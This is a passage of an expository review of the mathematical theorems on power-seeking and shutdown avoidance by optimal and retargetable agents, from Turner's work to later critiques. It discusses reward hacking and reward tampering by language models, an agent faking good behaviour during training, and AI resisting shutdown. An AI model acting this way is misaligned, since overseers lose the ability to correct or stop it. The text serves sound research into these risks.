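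Swapping shutdown and room A turns the list for going to shutdown into the list for going to room A. Such a relabeling of states is a permutation, written φ. Turner and colleagues say that one set of lists contains a copy of another if a permutation turns every list in the second set into a list in the first. They require φ to swap states in pairs or leave them in place, so applying it twice restores the original order. In the hallway, the options for staying on contain a copy of the only option for shutting down, with one option left over.

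We can relabel goals in the same way. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that assign the same rewards to the states in any order. If the rewards for shutdown and the two rooms are 3, 2 and 1, the orbit contains six reward functions.

| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room A |
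| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room B |

Shutdown is best in two of the six. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and room A turns those two rows into the two in which room A is best, so every goal that favours shutdown has a partner that favours staying on. The rows in which room B is best are extra. (The full orbit also shuffles the hallway's reward. With four different rewards there are 24 assignments, and shutdown is best in 8 of them, which is still a third.)

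The argument works for larger sets of options. Let $V_L(R)$ be the most the agent can achieve for goal $R$ by going left, and $V_R(R)$ the most it can achieve by going right. To avoid confusing the direction with the reward function, write these as $V_{\text{left}}(R)$ and $V_{\text{right}}(R)$. Suppose the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left, and that $R$ favours going left. Write $\phi R$ for the goal after the swap. Then

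$$V_{\text{left}}(\phi R)\;\le\;V_{\text{right}}(R)\;<\;V_{\text{left}}(R)\;\le\;V_{\text{right}}(\phi R).$$

The first inequality holds because a left-hand option does exactly as well at the swapped goal as its right-hand copy does at the original one. The middle inequality is the assumption that $R$ favours left. The last inequality holds because each copy does as well at the swapped goal as its left-hand original did at $R$. The swapped goal therefore favours right. Different goals have different swapped goals, so the goals that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

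Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote within each orbit. For two quantities $f_1$ and $f_2$ that depend on the goal, they write $f_1 \ge_{\text{most}} f_2$ if every orbit satisfies

$$\#\{f_1>f_2\}\;\ge\;\#\{f_1<f_2\}.$$

The comparison gives equal weight to each member of an orbit, a choice critics later objected to, and excludes members for which the two quantities are equal. The relation holds even if the remaining members split evenly, so "most" can mean exactly half of those that remain. Each of the main results therefore has an additional part with a stronger condition, under which the relation does not also hold in the other direction.

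The definition also covers probability distributions over goals, where φ swaps the states in the whole distribution. A single reward function is the case in which one goal has all the probability. A neutral distribution treats every state alike, so relabelling the states leaves it unchanged and its orbit has only one member. Anything that holds for most of the orbit must then hold for that distribution. Results about neutral distributions, like those in the earlier drafts, therefore follow from results about orbits.

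### Results for every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. It ignores any list that is never strictly best for any goal at any discount rate. If the lists available from state $s$ contain a copy of the remaining lists available from $s'$, then

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)$$

for every γ from 0 to 1 and every distribution $\mathcal{D}$ with bounded rewards. If $s$ also has a useful option that the copy does not include, it has strictly more POWER under every bounded neutral distribution when γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

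Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, in the same state $s$. If the lists that begin with $a$ contain a copy of those that begin with $a'$, two conclusions follow, each under a further condition.

1. If the agent can't return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much POWER on average, for most bounded distributions:
$$\mathbb{E}_{s_a}\big[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_a,\gamma)\big]\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_{a'}}\big[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_{a'},\gamma)\big],$$
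where $s_a$ and $s_{a'}$ are the next states.
2. If the agent can reach the states that follow $a$ or $a'$ only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent action, in $s$, then $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal, for most distributions of any kind:
$$P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma),$$
where $P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)$ is the probability that $a$ is optimal in $s$.

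The second condition is needed because, if a third action also led to the swapped states, relabelling them would change that action's value too, and it might then beat both of the others. Both conclusions again hold for every γ from 0 to 1. If the options after $a$ include a useful one beyond the copy, the inequalities are strict for neutral distributions when 0 < γ < 1.

In the hallway example, the proposition applies to a comparison of room A with shutdown, but neither has an advantage because each offers one lasting state. The result changes if the agent can go either to a junction that leads to rooms A and B or to a waiting room that leads only to shutdown. Swapping the waiting room with the junction, and shutdown with room A, turns the path to shutdown into a copy of the path to room A, which is only one of the junction's options. Going to the junction therefore tends to be optimal and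 to give the agent more POWER than going to the waiting room, however impatient the agent is.

This depends on the waiting room, because a copy has to match the original step by step. Suppose shutdown takes effect immediately, while staying on still requires one step in the junction. No swap can turn a list that visits only shutdown after the hallway into one that visits two different places. After removing the hallway's reward and rescaling, shutdown is worth its own reward, and staying on is worth

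$$(1-\gamma)\times\text{junction's reward}+\gamma\times\text{better room's reward}.$$

Now distribute rewards of 10, 9, 7 and 0 among shutdown, the junction and the rooms in all 24 ways.

| Shutdown's reward | Assignments | Shutdown best, γ = 0.5 | Shutdown best, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **14** | **8** |

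At γ = 0.5, shutdown is best in 14 of the 24 reward assignments, even though staying on offers more lasting states. Including the hallway's reward of −20 in the shuffle leaves the proportion the same, at 70 out of 120. A more patient agent gives less weight to one step in a bad place, so at γ = 0.95 shutdown is best in only a third of the assignments.

Waiting also affects POWER. In an example from one of the drafts, an agent can choose between two lasting states immediately or wait one step and choose among three. With uniformly distributed rewards, choosing immediately gives a POWER of 2/3 and waiting gives (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, so waiting gives more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

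### Results for average reward

The remaining results avoid the problem of timing by considering only how much reward the agent earns per step in the long run. One step in the junction then makes no difference. Turner and colleagues describe each policy by the share of its time that it eventually spends in each state:

$$\mathbf{d}=\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma).$$

They call this a recurrent state distribution. An agent that settles in room A has a share of 1 for that room and 0 everywhere else. An agent that alternates forever between two states has a share of 1/2 for each.

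Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns, $D$ and $D'$, both available from the agent's present state. It has two conditions. First, $D$ must contain a copy of $D'$. Second, any other pattern that could be strictly best must not visit any state that $D$ or $D'$ visits. Then

$$P_{\mathcal{D}}(D,1)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;P_{\mathcal{D}}(D',1),$$

where $P_{\mathcal{D}}(D,1)$ is the probability that some pattern in $D$ earns the highest average reward. The separation of states has the same purpose as in Proposition 6.9, which is to keep the swap from altering the value of anything outside the comparison.

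Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state $x$ in which the agent can stay for good. If there is at least one other such state within reach, then

$$P_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{all patterns except staying in }x,\,1)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;P_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{staying in }x,\,1).$$

With only one alternative, the vote can be tied. With a third lasting state, the inequality is strict for neutral distributions and the reverse relation cannot hold. The corollary covers the hallway with immediate shutdown, where Proposition 6.9 failed.

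The share of reward assignments that make shutdown the best option falls as the number of alternatives grows. With shutdown and $k$ other lasting states, there are $(k+1)!$ ways to assign $k+1$ different rewards. Shutdown has the highest reward in $k!$ of them, or one in $k+1$. That is 10% of the assignments with nine alternatives and 0.1% with 999. If we take the assignments that favour shutdown and swap its reward with an alternative's, we get a set that favours staying on, and each alternative gives a separate set. Turner and colleagues wondered whether an environment with a million suitable permutations would produce stronger incentives than one with a single permutation. In this simple case, more permutations do strengthen the incentive, because with $k$ swaps the assignments that favour staying on outnumber those that favour shutdown by $k$ to 1.

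Goals with tied rewards behave differently. Suppose a designer wants only to keep the agent out of one bad state, and gives that state a reward of 0 and every other lasting state a reward of 1. Of the $k+1$ such goals, $k$ make shutdown one of several equally good outcomes. The remaining goal makes shutdown the bad state, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for one more goal than shutdown is. This is consistent with the corollary, but only that one goal gives the agent a reason to resist.

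Turner and colleagues illustrated the corollary with Pac-Man. They kept the game's rules but removed its score, so the reward function can be anything. In the position they show, a player who goes left meets a ghost and dies. Death leads to a "game over" state that displays the final position and never changes. Going elsewhere lets the player reach many long-run patterns that are unavailable after going left. The corollary therefore implies that policies with the highest average reward tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions considered have nothing to do with eating dots.

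The conclusion depends on death being final, because an agent that tends not to settle in a particular state, such as a corner, may still pass through it unless the state is terminal. The result also doesn't show that the agent wants to survive. Each final position is a separate "game over" state, so the alternatives to dying now include dying later with the pieces arranged differently. For many of the goals that favour going right, the best plan may be to reach one of those other final positions.

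Average reward is a limiting case, and agents normally discount future reward. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that gains strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at any γ close enough to 1. Whether an action is optimal, however, can change abruptly with γ. Each reward function has policies that remain optimal once γ is high enough, but how high depends on the function. For example, an agent may be able to either earn $r$ on every step from now on or wait one step and then earn 1 on every step after that. It waits only if γ is above $r$. For any γ below 1, some $r$ lies between γ and 1, so no single discount rate is high enough for every reward function.

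### When the action with more POWER is usually worse

Although POWER is an average of optimal values, optimal policies don't always seek it. Turner and colleagues showed this with a small counterexample. With uniformly distributed rewards and as γ approaches 1, going north from the starting state leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and north-east with probability 2/3.

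Three rooms in a row produce the same figures. The agent can enter the first or second room from outside. It can stay in any room, or move from the first to the second and from the second to the third, but it can't go back.

| Where the agent enters | Rooms it can still settle in | POWER | Probability of being optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First room | All three | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Second room | Second and third | 2/3 | 2/3 |

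An agent that wants to end up in the second or third room gets there a step sooner by entering at the second. A patient agent loses very little from the delay, but a policy with even a small avoidable loss isn't optimal. POWER averages how well the agent does across all goals, so the large gain for goals that favour the first room outweighs the small losses for the rest. The probability of being optimal depends on how many goals favour each choice, regardless of how much the agent gains or loses under each goal.

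On AXRP, Turner gave a more familiar version. Someone has a device that can teleport them anywhere on Earth except one place, and they could spend an extra step upgrading it to reach that place too. The upgrade increases their power a little, but anyone who wants to be somewhere else will skip the upgrade and go there directly.

Theorem 6.13 doesn't conflict with this, because it predicts where an agent will end up, not its next action. Predicting the next action requires what Turner described as a fork in the road, where each branch leads to outcomes that the other can't reach. If the outcomes on one side contain a copy of those on the other, the larger side tends both to be optimal for average reward and to give more POWER. The three rooms are not a fork, since an agent that enters the first can still reach every outcome available from the second.

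The two measures can also diverge when the agent is impatient. One of the drafts describes an environment in which going right leaves the agent one more choice and going up leaves it none. When γ is 0.12 and high rewards are more common than low ones, going up is optimal with probability about 0.91. Turner and colleagues argued that a better definition of power would not remove this result, since any reasonable definition must count having a choice as more power than having none.

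### What the theorems explain about vases

The NeurIPS paper puts little emphasis on its origins in AUP. Its review of earlier research cites the AUP experiments for the speculation that a state's optimal value is strongly correlated across reward functions. It also notes that neural networks can learn regularities shared by the value functions of many goals, which suggested to Turner and colleagues that some states are valuable for many purposes.

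Proposition 6.6 supports part of that speculation. For a single goal, POWER is the normalised optimal value without the reward for the present state. If one state offers a copy of another's options plus others, at least as many goals in each orbit are better served from the first state as from the second. An action that removes options should therefore tend to move many attainable utilities in the same direction.

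AUP also needs the changes to be large enough to matter, and a vote doesn't measure their size. In the room with twenty vases, for example, the penalty for breaking the first one was negligible. The proposition can explain why random goals agree that something was lost, but it doesn't establish whether the penalty will be large enough to make the agent avoid the loss.

Turner and colleagues linked Proposition 6.9 to side effects in a remark about a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. They wrote that the proposition suggests optimal policies tend not to break the vase, because breaking it strictly reduces the available options. If so, the instrumental reasoning that worried Omohundro would also lead agents to protect objects that no designer had thought to mention.

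The remark needs qualifying, because the proposition requires more than a loss of options. Each thing the robot could do after breaking the vase must have a counterpart that it could do just as quickly after leaving the vase alone. Suppose the intact vase can stand permanently in any of four places, its remains can only lie where they fell, and each outcome takes one step to bring about. One of the five lasting outcomes requires a broken vase, so breaking the vase is optimal under a fifth of the possible assignments of five different rewards to those outcomes.

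If the robot could instead arrange the pieces in 96 ways, again in one step each, 96 of 100 outcomes would require a broken vase. Leaving the vase whole would still keep every option open, but for most random goals, the best choice would be to break it immediately. The more powerful choice would usually be a detour, as it is for the person with the teleporter.

The robot with the box poses a different problem. It breaks the vase because the straight path is one step shorter than the shortest path that spares the vase, so the step-by-step copy that Proposition 6.9 requires does not exist. Side effects often occur because the damage saves time on the task. The theorem better explains why an agent would not go out of its way to smash a vase than why it would walk around one.

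### Options that an agent could never find

POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that this gives some odd results. For example, one policy available to a lottery player is to buy the winning ticket, but nobody would call the player powerful for that reason.

They made the point with an agent that has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions and has to learn its environment by trial and error. Half of its actions take it left and half take it right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one lasting state and half to another. On the right there are three lasting states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and every other action leads to the third. By Proposition 6.6, going right gives more POWER for most distributions. In practice, though, the agent will almost certainly never find either of the two rare actions,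 so it has two usable options on the left and only one on the right.

For such agents, Turner and colleagues defined a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the policy the agent would follow. With uniform rewards and γ at 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. Once it knows how to reach the three easy states, it scores 3/4, and if it could find all five, it would score 5/6. By this measure, an agent can gain power by learning what its actions do, without changing its environment.

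## 2022–2026: from optimal policies to trained systems

The 2021 theorem concerns policies that are optimal for a reward function. Engineers instead train a neural network, using the reward as a signal for adjusting it. The network may end up far from optimal, and may learn to pursue something other than the reward. Turner and colleagues had conceded that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but expected their main conclusions to generalise.

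In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli argued that the proof depends on a property they called retargetability and never required optimality. An agent is retargetable if changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

### Agents that do not maximise

Their first example simplifies Pac-Man to three possible endings: a ghost kills the player, the player eats an apple, or the player eats a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. They compared four ways of choosing:

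- A maximiser picks the ending with the highest utility.
- A minimiser picks the ending with the lowest.
- A Boltzmann agent picks each ending with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{utility}}$, so it usually picks the best one but sometimes does not.
- A satisficer picks at random among the endings worth at least 3.

The table gives the probability that each agent dies.

| Utility of dying | Assignments | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann agent | Satisficer |
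|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Under 0.001 | 0 |

The maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann agent each favour survival in four of the six assignments. The satisficer favours survival in two and is equally likely to live or die in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli write in their caption that all four agents strictly prefer survival in two-thirds of the assignments, but their own figures show that the satisficer does so in only a third.

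The general definition uses a setting θ, which may be a utility function or any other input to the agent's decision rule, and a set Θ of permitted settings. Let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the agent chooses an outcome in the set $A$. The rule is $n$-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if each orbit has $n$ permutations that meet three conditions whenever θ makes $A$ likelier than $B$:

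1. Each permutation turns θ into a setting that makes $B$ likelier than $A$.
2. Each new setting is still in Θ.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even if they start from different ones.

Theorem 3.6 then states that in every orbit

$$\#\{\theta : f(B\mid\theta) > f(A\mid\theta)\}\;\ge\; n\,\#\{\theta : f(A\mid\theta) > f(B\mid\theta)\}.$$

The proof is by counting. Each setting that favours $A$ corresponds to $n$ settings that favour $B$, with none counted twice, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the settings that are not ties favour $B$. This answers the question, left open in 2021, of whether more permutations guarantee a stronger tendency.

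An agent can satisfy the definition without having any goal. In one of the paper's examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers gives five settings under which it survives, so $n$ is 5. An agent that dies under every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The second condition limits what the theorem can show about designers. If they would only ever consider the two utility functions that give death a utility of 10, every swap that saves the player leads outside Θ, and the theorem no longer supports any conclusion about survival.

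### Milder agents and the same count

The paper's appendix extends the result to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. The extension requires that $B$ contain $n$ copies of $A$ and that each swap leave the full set of options unchanged. Besides the four agents above, Turner and Tadepalli list agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and quantilisers, which choose at random from some top fraction of the options.

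Satisficers and quantilisers appeal to safety researchers because they optimise less hard than a maximiser. To illustrate what the theorem implies for them, suppose a quantiliser chooses at random from the best tenth of 1,000 possible outcomes, one of which is shutdown. Even if its goal ranks shutdown highest, it shuts down with a probability of only 1 in 100, whereas a maximiser with the same goal would certainly shut down, because the quantiliser is equally likely to choose any of the other 99 outcomes in the best tenth.

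Averaged over all the ways of assigning 1,000 different utilities, however, the two agents shut down equally often, 1 time in 1,000, as does an agent that picks an outcome at random. The symmetry between outcomes fixes this average, whatever the decision rule. The result shows that milder optimisation does not by itself make shutdown more common, but it gives little reason to describe all these agents as seeking anything.

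The agents need skill, since each must be able to bring about the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. The proof covers a quantiliser only if it starts by treating all outcomes as equally likely. One that starts from the plans a cautious person might follow could behave quite differently.

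### Leaving the first room

For most learning algorithms, nobody can calculate what the agent will do under every reward function. Turner and Tadepalli used the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* to show how one might still reason about such algorithms. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are so rare that the game was notoriously hard for learning agents.

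The player can move in four directions or jump. Suppose the reward depends only on the opening move. If going down has the highest reward, swapping its reward with another move's makes that other move best. There are four such swaps, so at least four-fifths of the reward functions without ties favour a move other than down. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the same holds for an agent that learns the rewards by trial and error.

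If every opening move except going down is fatal, an agent whose reward depends on the opening move will usually die. If the reward depends on where the agent ends up, it will usually go down, because a living player can reach more endings. The prediction therefore depends on whether the designer's setting controls rewards for actions or for final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli considered retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful in practice than retargetability over final outcomes.

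The main case concerns whether the agent leaves the first room. The reward depends on the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps, and far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it. If there were 50 inside and 10,000 outside, $n$ would be 200, and an agent that searched every possibility would leave the room for at least 200 of every 201 reward functions without ties.

Real learning algorithms can't search every possibility, so Turner and Tadepalli considered rewards for the items a player holds at the end, such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. DQN, the learning algorithm also used in the SafeLife comparison, never leaves the first room under any such reward. Changing the reward cannot redirect it, so it is not retargetable in this respect.

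A better algorithm might explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If the agent stays in the first room for the key's reward, it will leave to get the sword once the key's and sword's rewards are swapped. The paper also lists finishing with both items as possible. If both rewards are positive, having both items is worth more than having the key alone, so an agent able to get both would leave even without the swap. Turner and Tadepalli expected Go-Explore, an algorithm designed to explore much more widely, to be even more retargetable.

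"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" (2022) concluded that better reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable, because a useful algorithm can train an agent for many different tasks. The paper also attributed the apparent safety of agents in 2022 to their limited retargetability. Those agents could not learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist their designers.

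This plausibly explains why an incapable agent stays out of trouble, but it is a semi-formal argument about one game, not an experiment. Turner and Tadepalli also conjectured that a procedure that gradually approaches a power-seeking rule will show the same tendency after a finite amount of training. They did not see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. They noted that power-seeking need not be a concern when the agent is aligned, since people may want a useful robot to keep itself running.

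### What reward does to a network

By the time the paper appeared, Turner had come to think his earlier work rested on a mistake about reward. In a 2022 essay, he argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents whose main aim is reward, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations may not involve a goal of getting reward.

Turner's example was a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever made the robot notice the rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. The robot may later work out what the button does. It could then seize the button and press it all day, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to do so. Turner compared this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main goal.

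Textbooks contain proofs that certain algorithms converge to an optimal policy. Turner replied that these proofs assume the agent tries everything, and that an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. He wrote that, by the same logic, a person's learning would force them to take up drugs, however far away the drugs were.

The gridworld agents in the AUP experiments could try every action many times, so it is reasonable to treat them as nearly optimal. The SafeLife agents, however, learned with PPO, one of the algorithms that Turner's essay was about, and the AUP penalty was one more part of their reward. The penalty may have taught them to leave green patterns alone without making them aim to preserve their attainable utility.

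Turner and Tadepalli also warned in a footnote that reward adjusts a network but does not ensure that the network will keep pursuing reward in situations unlike its training. Turner later said that the 2021 paper made the mistake very strongly and the 2022 paper less so. He added disclaimers to the 2021 paper, and he had been reluctant to publicise the 2022 paper because he feared it would encourage misguided worries about utility maximisation.

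He remained proud of the first paper but thought the second was better for explaining power-seeking to machine learning researchers, because it had some chance of applying to realistic agents.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had argued in an earlier online exchange with Turner that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computing power. He thought such a policy was more like a cheat sheet than a skill, so studying it could mislead people about intelligent agents. Turner disagreed at the time, but later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him had been a serious error that made the work much less influential.

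### What the theorems might still predict

Turner's note also said that he still thought the theorems were informative about utility functions that an agent represents internally and uses to make plans, whatever reward function its designers used in training. On this reading, applying the theorems to a trained system requires a further premise about which internal goals training produces.

In the original exchange, he had offered a defence that assumes the agent is competent, which is a much weaker assumption than optimality. He could not predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he could predict that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that most goals are easier to achieve while switched on, a capable agent with such a goal can see it too.

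This defence does not answer another of Ngo's objections, that the goals networks learn may be distributed quite differently from the reward functions counted in a theorem. For instance, training might be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing agents that plan. The rule-following agents could earn plenty of reward under almost any reward function without developing instrumental goals.

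Turner's argument about reward relies on instrumental convergence and does not show that agents would be harmless. He reasoned that a robot that cares about clearing up rubbish would avoid pressing its own reward button, because the extra reinforcement would change what it cares about. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had prompted the essay, remarked that such a robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone else from changing its values. Omohundro had described this goal-protecting motive in 2008.

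Later writers disagreed about how much these results predict. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence results are more likely to predict an agent's behaviour if the agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises philosophical doubts about the theorems' bearing on existential risk.

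### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to supply the missing premise. They assumed that a trained agent learns a goal, which they treated as a reward function for simplicity, and asked which goals are compatible with its training.

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" divides the states of the environment into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in the visited states are optimal. The paper's example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fitted two goals, getting the coin and getting to the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent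 ignored it and ran to the end.

In the shutdown setting, the agent is in a new state where it can shut down or do something else, and none of the states it can reach from there, including shutdown, appeared in training. Krakovna and Kramar argued that exchanging the rewards of two of these unseen states leaves a goal in the training-compatible set, because the exchange changes nothing the agent saw in training. The proof exchanges the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state $x$ that the agent can visit repeatedly.

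The agent visits the shutdown state only once. Let $V$ be the discounted number of times it can visit $x$, and suppose $V$ is above 1. If all rewards are at least 0 and shutting down is optimal, then

$$r_{\text{off}} \;\ge\; V\,r_x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{\text{off}} > r_x.$$

After the exchange, repeatedly visiting $x$ is worth $V\,r_{\text{off}}$ and shutting down is worth only $r_x$, so the agent stays on, provided the rewards are not all zero. Each suitable state gives a separate exchange, so with $n$ such states, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the untied goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown.

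More states are suitable when the agent is more patient. If the agent can reach a room in $k$ steps and then stay there, $V = \gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma)$. At γ = 0.9, $V$ is above 1 for any room up to 22 steps away. At γ = 0.5, only rooms one step away qualify.

An example shows how the bound relates to the actual share of goals. Suppose the agent can shut down or go to one of four rooms, each one step away, and γ is 0.9. Staying in a room is worth ten times the room's reward, ignoring the shared one-step delay.

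| Rewards assigned to shutdown and the four rooms | Share of assignments that favour shutdown |
|---|---|
| 100, 8, 6, 3, 1 | 20% |
| 10, 8, 6, 3, 1 | 0% |

With the first set, shutdown is the best option only when its reward is 100, because the best room is then worth 80. With the second set, shutdown is worth less than a room worth 80 even when its reward is 10.

This result comes partly from a modelling choice. In the 2021 theorems, an agent in a terminal state keeps collecting that state's reward forever. Here it collects the reward once, which gives survival an extra advantage. The ban on negative rewards matters for the same reason. If every outcome had a reward of −1, staying in a room would give a total of −10 and shutting down would give −1, so the agent would shut down. Designers often use negative rewards, for example to discourage wasted moves.

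### How likely are the assumptions?

Krakovna and Kramar listed their assumptions and asked for research into how likely each was to hold:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The agent cares enough about later rewards.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

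Random selection is the hardest assumption to accept, and CoinRun itself is evidence against it. The training-compatible set includes goals that assign rewards to unseen states in every possible way. An agent with a goal drawn at random from this set would have no particular reason to run to the end of an unfamiliar level. The actual agent did run there, so it had generalised a simple pattern from training to new situations. If networks usually generalise in this way, counting all compatible goals may be a poor guide to the ones they learn.

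Such a bias could make power-seeking rarer or more common than the count suggests. It could be rarer because developers try to train agents to accept correction, and an agent might carry that habit into new situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect more power-seeking instead. A capable agent with a misaligned goal might behave well in training because it predicts that its supervisors would penalise anything else. The high reward it earned would then strengthen the misaligned goal. After training, the agent could recognise that its situation had changed and seek power more directly.

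This account predicts the same behaviour as Krakovna and Kramar's, but for a different reason. In their model, the agent avoids shutdown because training did not constrain the rewards of unfamiliar states. Here, training itself favours a goal that leads to power-seeking. This account also requires the agent to understand its own training, which their theorem does not.

### Evidence from trained language models

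A direct test of the theorems would train many agents in the same environment, move the rewards around between runs, and count how many agents avoided shutdown. Testing a finished language model cannot do this, because the model was trained on rewards its developers chose, and its behaviour doesn't show what most other rewards would have produced. A model that accepts shutdown is consistent with the theorems, which allow exceptions, and a model that resists may do so for reasons unrelated to them.

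Tests on language models can still inform the assumptions that connect the theorems to real systems, such as whether a model has goals and what they are. Turner returned to this question in 2025, when people asked him whether reward hacking had refuted his essay. Language models often find unintended ways to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. He argued that this behavior exploits how a task is specified, which differs from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake.

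Turner cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, which he took as support for his view. The low number shows that the training rarely produced tampering, but it is weaker evidence about motive. A model might also leave its reward function alone because it has learned that people disapprove of tampering, or because it has not noticed the opportunity.

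One critic replied that the 2022 essay applied only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that language models hack their tests precisely because they optimise reward. Another reader asked for evidence of this. Turner held that nobody yet had a reliable way to tell whether reward was the motive, because different motives can produce identical behaviour. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" might be using a loose expression for doing well, imitating text about AI, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for itself.

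The same difficulty would affect a test in which a language model disabled its off-switch. The model might be trying to finish its task, repeating a familiar story about machines, misunderstanding which instruction takes priority, or valuing its own survival. Only the first explanation would be an example of instrumental convergence, because the model would be staying on to achieve another goal. To separate these explanations, researchers could change the task so that shutdown no longer interferes with it, or state clearly that the shutdown instruction comes first. If the model then stopped resisting, a general desire to survive would be an unlikely cause. Removing the conflict with the task would also help distinguish an instrumental motive from a copied story.

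In 2022 Turner thought that an agent early in training would know nothing about reward and so could not learn to pursue it. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the training could strengthen thoughts about it. They may also have learned from their reading that intelligent machines pursue reward, and then behave that way themselves. Turner therefore came to consider reward-seeking more likely, though he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously.

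He set out what would prove him wrong. Across varied tasks, a model from ordinary training would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time when it could have only one. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. To rule out imitation, researchers could repeat the result with a model whose training data contained nothing about AI. The same control would be useful in studying shutdown. The theorems explain shutdown avoidance by the options it keeps open, but a model trained on stories about rebellious machines could resist shutdown without considering its options.

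## 2023–2026: whether the theorems support instrumental convergence

Writers who expect advanced AI to seize power often appeal to instrumental convergence, which the 2021 theorems appeared to prove. Several philosophers have since examined whether the theorems do prove it. They mostly accepted the mathematics but disputed what follows from it.

### Three claims under one name

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a later version of his paper on the theorems, separated three claims that Bostrom's thesis and the arguments built on it tend to run together:

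- **Usefulness:** power and a few other things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals.
- **Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom inferred that agents would pursue certain things from the fact that those things are useful for many goals. Thorstad offers money as a counterexample. It would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Even fewer people want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

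The NeurIPS paper already distinguished usefulness from pursuit. Its results on POWER concern usefulness, and its results on which action is optimal concern pursuit, at least for an agent that always acts optimally. The example of three rooms in a row showed that the two can diverge.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad's "premise shifting" objection is that Turner and colleagues argued for the wrong claim. The case for catastrophe depends on agents trying to disempower people. On Thorstad's reading, the theorems show at most that an agent already trying to disempower people would resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents gather resources at others' expense.

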